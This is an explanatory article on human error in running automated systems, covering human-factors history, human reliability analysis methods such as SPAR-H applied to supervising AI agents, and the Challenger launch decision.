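# Human error in running powerful automated systems, and what it implies for managing AI

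## What human error means in an automated system

Human error in automated systems covers the failures people cause when they start, set up, monitor or shut down machines that otherwise run on their own. These include autopilots, reactor controls, trading programs and, more recently, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. Psychologists began studying the subject seriously during the Second World War. They first called the field engineering psychology, and it is now mostly known as human factors. James Reason, a British psychologist whose terms much of the field has adopted, counted as an error any planned activity that misses its goal "without the intervention of some chance agency". Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, repeats his example of a pedestrian who is hit by falling space debris and so fails to cross the street, but has made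 no error.

### Pilot error in the 1940s

During the Second World War, crews of the B-17 and several other American aircraft kept crashing on landing, although the pilots were very well trained and the aircraft worked as designed. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, examined the cockpits. According to *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), the controls for the flaps and the landing gear were side by side, looked nearly identical, and were used one after the other. Pilots under stress often raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47, a transport, didn't make this mistake, because its two controls were farther apart and worked differently. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

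In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, working at the same laboratory, reported on 460 errors in using controls and, separately, 270 in reading instruments. They asked pilots to describe in detail one error they had made or watched someone else make, then sorted and counted the answers. Fitts called this the critical-incident technique in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (1949).

An undated newspaper story, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives figures from what is almost certainly the air force study on controls. The pilot worked the wrong control in half of the errors, adjusted a control too far, too little or too slowly in nearly a fifth, and forgot to do something in nearly another fifth. Confusing flaps with wheels accounted for one error in eight.

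*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), the Aero Medical Laboratory's report on instruments, gives an equally clear example, the altimeter. It showed height up to about 40,000 feet with three pointers on a dial less than three inches across, so a pilot had to tell apart some 2,000 intervals. In 36 of the report's 270 accounts (13%), the pilot misread it by exactly 1,000 feet, usually thinking he was higher than he was. One B-29 pilot, practising landings at night, flew the whole circuit 1,000 feet too low and hit an open field short of the runway. The errors in the report were not mainly beginners' errors, since 125 of the accounts concerned first pilots and only 48 concerned cadets.

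Fitts and Jones assumed from the start that design lay behind many "pilot errors". Stories that pilots volunteer from memory cannot prove this or provide a rate of error per flight. The contrast between the B-17 and the C-47 is better evidence, because the error varied with the layout. The categories for control errors have also lasted. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), a follow-up, adapted the questions to driving and computers. The control errors in those two settings were very similar, but the categories for misread instruments carried over less well.

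Fitts also had an arithmetical reason for studying the human part of a system. If the machine's and the person's errors are independent, their squares add. Suppose the machine contributes a typical error of 10 units and the person one of 50. The total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. A perfect machine would lower that to 50, a 2% reduction, while halving the person's error, say with a better dial, would lower it to about 27. This calculation applies to errors that scatter around a target, such as those in a navigator's position fix, but not to mistakes like pulling the wrong lever.

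### Slips, mistakes and violations

Reason became interested in error one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea and his cat howled for food. He opened a tin and spooned the cat food into the teapot. This was a slip, a right intention carried out wrongly. Both routines were so familiar that he did them without thinking, and the noise led him to mix a step from one into the other. A lapse is a slip of memory. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of forgetting to indicate at a road junction.

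In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong, usually because the person misunderstands the situation. A driver who takes the road she thinks is quickest, not knowing it has closed, may drive faultlessly and still arrive late. Reason, borrowing from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, distinguished between applying a ready-made rule that does not fit and making a mistake while working out a new problem for which no rule exists. Both kinds of mistake are harder to catch than a slip such as putting cat food in a teapot, because someone can follow a bad plan for a long time with every step looking correct.

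Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes violations from errors because a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as driving at 40 in a 30 zone because one is late. Most violations are well meant, or at least ordinary. They save time or get round a rule that workers find impractical. Reason pointed out that these benefits are immediate, while the possible harm is far outside most people's experience. He therefore doubted that harsher punishment would achieve much and preferred procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the job.

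Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, argued that the types of error have different mechanisms and need different remedies. Differently shaped levers prevent a slip but don't help a pilot who is sure he is 1,000 feet higher than he is. One accident can also involve several types. In Reason's account of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, a slip early in the test left the reactor at too low a power. The operators could not raise it to the level they wanted and deliberately continued against procedure, partly because they did not understand the reactor's physics.

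### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by a person in direct contact with the system, such as a B-17 pilot pulling the wrong lever. Its effect is immediate and usually brief. A latent condition is a weakness that lies unnoticed until an event exposes it. The B-17's two levers, for example, had been placed next to each other years before any pilot pulled the wrong one. Designers, managers and procedure writers create latent conditions, and their decisions need not have been bad. Some of these conditions provoke errors, as short staffing and time pressure do. Others weaken the defences, as when an alarm is so unreliable that nobody trusts it.

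Reason pictured the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely causes an accident, because holes in many slices have to line up at the same moment. He concluded that the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and repair them before an accident happens.

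The idea of latent conditions is easy to overuse. Almost every workplace has an awkward procedure or an understaffed night shift, and most of these never contribute to an accident, so an investigator who looks for a latent condition will find one whether or not it made a difference. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the general point that an investigator's starting model directly shapes how the investigation is done and, through that, its results.

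### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Automation removed some human errors and added others. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots still select the wrong switches and misread instruments, as they did in the 1940s, and must now also avoid confusing the modes of automated flight systems. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms for how people relate to automation.

Use means voluntarily switching an automated function on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output or lack of an alert instead of checking for oneself, is a form of misuse. Misuse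 in Parasuraman and Riley's sense involves no intent to harm, unlike in AI policy, where the word normally refers to criminals or hostile states using a system for harmful ends.

Disuse is the opposite failing, neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. False alarms are a common cause, and there are many of them when designers ignore how rare the danger is. For example, a detector might catch 99% of real faults and give a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings. If one reading in 10,000 is a real fault, then in a million readings it will flag 99 faults and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly 99 alarms in 100 will be false, and an operator who learns this has some reason to ignore the next one.

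The fourth term, abuse, refers to designers automating a function, and managers introducing the automation, without regard for how it affects the performance of the people who remain. Those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. For example, a hospital might automate its drug orders and leave a nurse with only a queue of alerts to clear. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator who trusts the automation too much and one who ignores every alarm may both be working in conditions that other people created.

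### Complexity and coupling

The harm an error does depends on the system it happens in. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too fast or too rigidly for people to intervene.

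A post office is simple and loosely coupled. A letter in the wrong tray stays there until someone notices it, and everyone can see how it got there. A dam is simple but tightly coupled. Engineers know what the water will do once the wall gives way, but they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, budgets and rules affect one another in odd ways, but there is nearly always time to fix problems. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A fault in one part can cause a puzzling reading in another, and the operators may have only minutes to understand it.

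That combination makes contradictory demands on people. Complexity requires staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow responses drilled in advance. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, though other researchers dispute this. A system's complexity and coupling can also change. An office where a clerk approves each refund by hand has slack, but it loses much of that slack when a program issues thousands of refunds a minute.

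### The dispute over the label

The newspaper ran the air force's figures under a headline blaming pilots. Fitts and Jones had gathered reports of pilot error to show how much cockpit design was to blame. Safety researchers still disagree about whether "operator error" can be called the cause of an accident.

There is a case for treating human error as a cause of accidents. People do press wrong keys, some are reckless, and anyone planning a hazardous plant needs to know how often to expect such behavior. James Reason wrote in 1995 that human failures had become a greater threat to complex systems than technical ones. The domino model of the 1930s went further, depicting an accident as a row of falling dominoes, one of them labeled "fault of the person". Reason later acknowledged that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and is legally convenient, but he did not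 count these as reasons to think it correct.

The safety researchers David Woods, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson hold that investigators who find human error still have to explain it. The action usually made sense to the person at the time, given what that person knew, wanted and was attending to, and an investigator has to recover that view. For example, a pilot at 1,000 feet who believes he is at 2,000 may keep descending because that would be correct at 2,000 feet. Blaming an individual also leaves the contributing factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur, as the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) observes. James Reason likewise held that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. He cited a judgement from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless.

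Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known, makes the operator's view hard to reconstruct. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some readers how a historical episode had turned out. They judged that outcome more likely than did readers who had not been told, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator also knows the outcome, so she knows which of twenty readings mattered, while the operator had all twenty and no reason yet to single that one out.

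Explaining why an act made sense to the operator does not excuse it. If good local reasons were enough to clear the operator, they would clear everyone, including the designer who put the levers side by side and the manager who cut the night shift. Reason wanted organisations to agree openly on a line between blameless and blameworthy acts, partly because people will not report their errors without one. The need to count errors also conflicts less with the critics' view than it seems to, because a figure for wrong-lever errors per thousand landings describes a pilot and a cockpit together, and it changes when someone alters the lever. The term "human error" can describe what happened, but it is nearly always incomplete as an explanation.

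### Three roles around an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions, with little or no approval of each step. It might repair a company's code, or answer customers and issue refunds. The people involved have three roles. The developer trains the underlying model, sets its default behaviour and may build in interlocks, which block a dangerous action whatever the operator does. The organisation that deploys the agent connects it to files and accounts, and decides what it may change and how many people will watch it. The supervisor, an operator in the sense used for reactors and aircraft, follows the agent's work, approves or refuses some of its actions and can stop it.

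Suppose such an agent deletes a customer database. The supervisor may have approved the command without reading it. The organisation may have given the agent access to live data when a copy would have been enough, and the developer may have shipped a product that asks for approval so often that most people stop reading the requests. In Reason's terms, the supervisor's approval is an active failure, and the organisation's and developer's decisions are latent conditions. The scheme fits this case less neatly than a cockpit accident, because the agent, rather than a person, chose and carried out the act. The three roles can also overlap. A programmer who installs an agent on her own laptop both deploys and supervises it, and a developer whose staff run its agents on the company's own network fills all three roles.

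## Estimating how often operators will make mistakes

Accident statistics are a poor guide to how often operators make mistakes. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that human error causes 75% of aviation accidents and, directly or indirectly, 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. These figures leave out all the occasions when there was no accident. Suppose operators restart a pump 10,000 times, get it wrong ten times and cause one accident. Human error then accounts for 100% of the accidents, but the operators' error rate is 1 in 1,000.

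The nuclear industry estimates the second kind of figure with human reliability analysis (HRA), which is part of a wider assessment of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. An analyst first identifies where a human failure could turn a fault into an accident, such as a crew not closing off a leaking steam generator in time. She breaks the crew's job into tasks and gives each one a nominal human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at it on one occasion under ordinary conditions. She then multiplies that probability by factors for time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the controls and displays, and adjusts for how one person's error can make another's more likely. If the leak occurs once in 100 years and the crew fails to handle it one time in 50, an unhandled leak would be expected about once in 5,000 years.

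### THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, developed the first widely used method for estimating human error rates in the early 1960s, originally for work on nuclear weapons. In 1983 he and a colleague, Guttmann, published a handbook that applied the method, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), to nuclear power plants. The analyst draws a job as a tree that branches at each step, depending on whether the step is done correctly, and looks up the probability of an error at each one. The handbook puts the chance of picking the wrong control from a group of lookalikes, as B-17 pilots did with the flap and gear levers, at 0.003 if only labels distinguish the controls and at 0.001 if they are arranged in clearly marked groups by function.

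Filling in a THERP tree takes a long time. In Britain in the mid-1980s, Jeremy Williams devised a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in which the analyst matches the whole task to one of a few general types. A routine, highly practised task starts with an error probability of 0.02. Each adverse condition has a maximum multiplier (11 for a shortage of time), and the analyst judges how much of the maximum effect applies. If the analyst judges that 40% applies, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5, and the error probability rises to 0.1.

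Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method's manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. SPAR-H has two basic kinds of task, each with a starting error probability. The probability is 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 0.001 for action (carrying out a known response). Eight factors then raise or lower it: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes.

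The manual is unclear about where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, later reconstructed the multipliers' history. The developers took values from THERP and other sources where they could and otherwise relied on expert judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a company's software at night, and a monitoring program alerts the operator that the agent has started copying customer records to an unfamiliar server. The copy may be a legitimate backup or a serious error. The operator would normally need six minutes to find out which, but the transfer will finish in four.

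In SPAR-H, having about two-thirds of the usual time for a diagnosis counts as barely adequate, which has a multiplier of 10. High stress has a multiplier of 2. The analyst rates the problem as moderately complex because the agent has several related jobs running, and this has a multiplier of 2 as well. She leaves the other five factors at their nominal value of 1. With a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, the result is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis.

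Multiplying in this way can produce impossible answers. If the company also had no written procedure for such an alert, the multiplier for that would be 50, and the "probability" would be 20. SPAR-H therefore requires a correction whenever three or more factors are adverse. With N as the nominal probability and C as the product of the multipliers, the corrected figure is

N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1).

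This amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 40 gives 40 to 99, or 40 chances in 139, which is a probability of about 0.29. Including the missing procedure gives 0.95 instead of 20.

Nobody has calibrated these multipliers for supervising AI agents. The starting value of 0.01 is meant for a trained reactor crew with good procedures and familiar instruments, and an operator who has never seen an agent copy records to an unfamiliar server has none of these. SPAR-H also produces a single probability of failure, but the operator in this example can fail in two ways, by letting a harmful transfer continue or by stopping a legitimate backup. A company would need to estimate these separately because their consequences are very different.

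### Adding a second checker

The obvious remedy is to have a second operator check the first one's judgement. Suppose the second operator, working alone, would misjudge 5% of such alerts. If the two operators' errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1.4% of cases (0.29 × 0.05).

Their errors are unlikely to be independent. Both operators look at the same screen, have had the same training, and may both believe that the agent makes backups at night. The second operator may also hear the first one's opinion before forming her own. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence, which SPAR-H adopted. The higher the level, the closer the second person's chance of failing is to certainty if the first has failed. Under high dependence, it is halfway between her usual rate of 5% and certainty, which is (1 + 0.05)/2, or 52.5%.

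| Dependence | Distance moved towards certainty | Second operator fails if the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | 5% | 1.4% |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 5.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 15% |
| Complete | All the way | 100% | 29% |

Under high dependence, the second operator only about halves the risk. Choosing a better checker hardly helps, because even someone who never made an error alone would repeat half of the first operator's errors, and both would be wrong 14% of the time. Reducing the dependence from high to low lowers the chance that both are wrong from 15% to 2.8%. The company might do this by giving the second operator the agent's raw activity log and withholding the first operator's conclusion until she has reached her own.

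An analyst chooses the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew does both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new information appears in between. These questions are reasonable, but the fractions of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are conventions, not measurements of people checking each other. The nuclear industry is still revising how it handles dependence. In November 2025 the NRC invited comments on new guidance, and *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026) responded by proposing the use of AI in the analysis.

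The same arithmetic applies when one of the checkers is an AI system. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that developers should judge an AI assistant by how often it and its human partner both miss the same hazard. In the paper's example, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). A mediocre assistant can therefore be very useful, provided that its errors differ from the person's. The paper largely assumes that they do, reasoning that AI systems and people fail in distinct ways. At THERP's high level of dependence, both would miss 13% of hazards. The joint miss rate may well rise toward that figure if the person reads the AI system's "no hazard found" before looking for herself.

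### Tests against real crews

The largest test of these methods was the International HRA Empirical Study, in which 14 licensed crews dealt with emergencies in a nuclear control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts, who did not know the results, predicted how the crews would perform. *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Lois and colleagues, describes the emergencies as a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The organisers compared the analysts' probabilities and their explanations of what would make each task hard.

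Small changes in a scenario greatly affected how often crews failed. In the basic version of the tube rupture, one of 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator within the time allowed. In a harder version, a steam line also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a leaking tube were missing. Seven of the 14 crews failed. The crews had the same jobs and much the same training in both versions, but in the harder one the evidence didn't match the pattern they had learned to recognise.

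Analysts could often tell the harder tasks from the easier ones, but their probabilities for the same task commonly differed by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to underestimate failure on the hardest tasks. No method was best overall. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues attributed much of the weakness to the analysis done before the probabilities are calculated. An analyst who only rates a list of factors can miss how a scenario will mislead a crew, and adjusting the probability with multipliers cannot correct for that omission.

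A later US study repeated the comparison in an American plant's simulator and had different teams apply the same method, to separate disagreement between methods from disagreement between analysts. The teams still differed. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes such discrepancies to a lack of clear guidance. They could easily arise in the AI alert example. An analyst who thinks four minutes is enough and the problem is ordinary, but accepts that stress is high, gets 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Another, whose judgement is just as defensible, agrees about the stress but rates the time as barely adequate and the problem as highly complex, with a multiplier of 5, and gets 0.50, which is 25 times higher.

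Simulator studies are also too small to check most of the probabilities that analysts use. If a crew's true chance of failure is 1 in 100, there is an 87% chance that 14 crews will all succeed. That result would also be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The studies can expose a bad estimate for a hard task, on which many crews fail, but they cannot show whether the failure probability for an easy task is 0.01 or 0.001. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, still named the lack of validated models and data as a main obstacle to accurate estimates.

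The NRC's newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) described in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, tries to connect the estimates more closely to how people think and to recorded performance. Its data set covers 20 factors with 133 more specific attributes. This gives analysts more detail to work with than SPAR-H's eight factors, but also more judgements to disagree about.

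### What the estimates are good for

Critics of HRA say that it produces false precision. A figure such as 0.29 looks like a measurement, although changing one rating can move it tenfold. SPAR-H's correction can also wrongly lower the estimate when conditions get worse. Barely adequate time and poor training each multiply the base error probability of 0.01 by 10, which gives 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, or certain failure. If the operator is also highly stressed, the estimate falls to 0.67, because the correction applies only when there are at least three adverse factors.

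HRA is also better suited to slips than to mistakes. An error in pressing a button is much the same each time and can be counted. But a crew that misreads an emergency may take a series of wrong actions, and a separate probability for each one doesn't capture their common cause. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) adds that the established methods treat stress and workload as fixed multipliers, although in an emergency these rise, fall and affect each other. The paper also criticizes the methods for assigning one error probability to one operator when a crew runs the control room. It proposes using several language models to simulate the crew members instead. This could represent people conferring and misleading each other, but the simulated operators would need checking against real ones too.

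Organisations get even less attention. SPAR-H covers management and safety culture under a factor called work processes, which can at most double the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis. Understaffing or a rushed launch may be counted indirectly, as less time or more stress, but only if the analyst knows about it. Reason's latent conditions are largely organisational problems like these, so an analysis of the operator's task alone can miss the decisions that made the task hard.

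Defenders of the method reply that analysts mainly need to know which tasks are the most dangerous and which changes would help most. Some evidence suggests that HRA can do this. In a British trial that Barry Kirwan published in 1997, 30 assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose real rates he knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate. That margin is wide, since an estimate of 0.01 would fall within it if the real rate were anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. But error rates range from nearly 1 to less than 0.0001, so estimates this rough can still separate the most error-prone tasks from the least.

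For the AI alert, comparing remedies is more useful than the 0.29 estimate itself. If the company made the agent's transfers wait until the operator had the full six minutes, the time factor would drop to 1 and the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 0.04. Calming the operator, if that were possible, would only lower it to 0.2. A second checker under high dependence would lower it to 0.15, so extra time looks better than an extra person unless the two people work independently. This ranking also depends on the multipliers, but it is less sensitive to errors in them. For example, time would still matter more than stress if its true multiplier were 5 instead of 10.

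### Attempts to apply the method to AI supervision

Researchers have begun to ask whether HRA can cover people who work with AI, but they have produced few numerical estimates. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) asked how an analyst should include the AI system when estimating a person's reliability, and whether a method built for fixed tasks still works when the tasks and interactions change. Although an analysis of a reactor procedure can stay valid for years, one of a person supervising an AI agent may be out of date after the next software update, because the agent will behave differently and ask for help at different times.

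*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) took error probabilities from the data behind the NRC's newer method and applied them to people working with AI in industrial plants. These probabilities give an analyst a starting point, but they do not come from measurements of people supervising AI.

Two papers at a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in July 2026 addressed this problem. In one of them, *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software on a Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. They divided the crew's response into five tasks and estimated the chance of error in each. For holding the control column, stress and poor attention raised the estimated probability of one kind of error from 0.00029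 to 0.0008. The most error-prone task was trimming the aircraft by hand.

The authors present this as a study of conflict between people and AI, but the software was an ordinary automatic control that reacted to one sensor, and they leave the failures of AI systems to future work. They also knew how the flight had ended when they chose which failures to model. The high figure for human error in trimming by hand partly reflects a physical limit, because the aircraft was by then flying too fast for the crew to turn the trim wheel. The crew had contributed to the speed, though, by leaving the automatic throttle on.

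In the conference paper *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether analysts can assess the human part with existing methods or must treat the person and the AI system as one unit. Bye, who works at the institute that runs the Halden simulator and took part in the international study, leaves this as a research question. He doubts that analysts can keep assuming people will intervene competently after long periods of only monitoring. He also notes that an AI system that is right 94% of the time might be acceptable in other applications, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. He therefore prefers to confine the AI system's inputs and outputs and base the safety case on conventional backup systems. If that works, the plant's safety no longer depends on accurately estimating how likely the person watching the AI is to make a mistake.

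Supervisors of AI agents often lack the information they need. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. SPAR-H multiplies the failure rate by 50 for missing or misleading displays, which alone would raise the rate for diagnosis to 0.5. But this user would miss every such error, so her true failure rate is 1, regardless of her stress or training. The paper recommends measuring whether supervisors detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, and how much mental effort it takes, rather than just confirming that an approval step exists. It adds that nobody has established the right threshold for oversight when one person supervises many agents at once.

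Such measurements should be easier to make than they were for reactors, because a company can replay recorded alerts whose correct answers it knows, without a full control-room simulator. If 100 operators each judged one alert and the true failure rate were 29%, the measured rate would normally fall within nine percentage points of that. The trial would have to reproduce working conditions, including the time limit and the long stretches when nothing is wrong, since operators who expect a test will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night.

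## Deciding whether a system is ready to launch

Before anyone supervises a system, a manager has to decide whether it is ready to run. The manager usually knows the consequences of a delay, such as a missed date or a waiting customer, but it is much harder to know how likely the system is to fail. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 is one of the most thoroughly documented cases of such a decision going wrong. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before, but experienced managers who believed it was safe overruled them.

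### The O-ring record

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, with the secondary ring backing up the primary. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither organisation had expected hot gas to reach the rings.

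The first sign of trouble came in a pressure test in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew. The joint bent open where the designers had expected it to close, which loosened the rings' fit. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two further memos in 1978 and 1979, and investigators never found a reply to either.

On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so its managers signed a waiver. Several of them still believed that the secondary ring would work in nearly all cases.

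Another flight came back with damaged rings in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. The managers relied on this margin of about 5% and kept flying. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring at a booster's nozzle, where the predicted maximum was 0.070 inches. Marshall then imposed a launch constraint, a formal ruling that the shuttle should not fly until the problem was under control. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row.

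That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, asked for a team to work on the joint. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he wrote that without one, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Thiokol set up a team in August. By October, Robert Ebeling, a manager involved in its work, was complaining of constant delays in a report that began with the word "HELP!"

One of the safety checks was probably making the problem worse. Early in 1984, Marshall had raised the air pressure used to test the joints for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which could let hot gas through at ignition. The commission recorded heat or gas reaching the rings between segments on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen.

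### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) the night before the launch. In the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers expected cold rubber to be harder and therefore slower to seal. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

That evening Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. As participants later told the Presidential Commission, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against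 the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the limit might delay the shuttle until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

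Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He was used to arguing to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night he found himself trying to prove that they were not, and he said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

The change in the burden of proof decided the outcome because there was so little evidence either way. Nobody had launched a shuttle with joints below 53°F. If a launch requires proof of safety, missing data is a reason to wait, but the managers required proof of danger to justify a delay, so missing data became a reason to launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of them had held. Boisjoly agreed. Although he was right about the danger, he could not have met the standard his managers applied.

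Mulloy considered the question settled at his level and did not refer it to a higher one, so the launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers never heard that Thiokol had objected. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### What the undamaged flights showed

The argument about the 75°F flight rested on a statistical mistake. The participants compared only the seven flights on which heat or gas had reached the O-rings. The worst two were at opposite ends of the temperature range, one at 53°F with three affected rings and one at 75°F with two, so temperature seemed to make no difference. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data and noted that people had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these contributed no information. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the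 introduction to their article.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table covers 23 flights and omits one whose boosters sank. The middle column shows that damage happened in both warm and cold weather, but readers also need the right-hand column to see that every cold flight had damage and most warm flights did not.

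If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The stronger leak test might explain part of the pattern, since all four cold flights came after it was introduced. But six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the chance that those six would include the four coldest is still only about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence that temperature mattered, because the cutoff for "cold" was chosen after looking at the data.

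Dalal and his colleagues estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered the chance to about 2%. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. If the estimates are right, waiting would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, so launching made sense only if a delay would have done more than 11% as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. Even at 60°F, the estimate implies that the design would fail about once in 50 launches.

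Nobody made such an estimate that night. NASA had long resisted calculating the probability of accidents, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". Boisjoly had reached the right conclusion by inspecting the recovered boosters himself. He saw that the grease between the rings was blacker, and covered a wider arc, after the flight at 53°F than after the one at 75°F.

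### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what had happened as the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. At first, no gas was supposed to touch the O-rings. Later, some erosion was acceptable if enough rubber remained, and eventually erosion was acceptable because it had happened before. The managers held the required reviews and signed the required waivers, and unlike a driver who knowingly does 40 in a 30 zone, they mostly did not think they were breaking rules.

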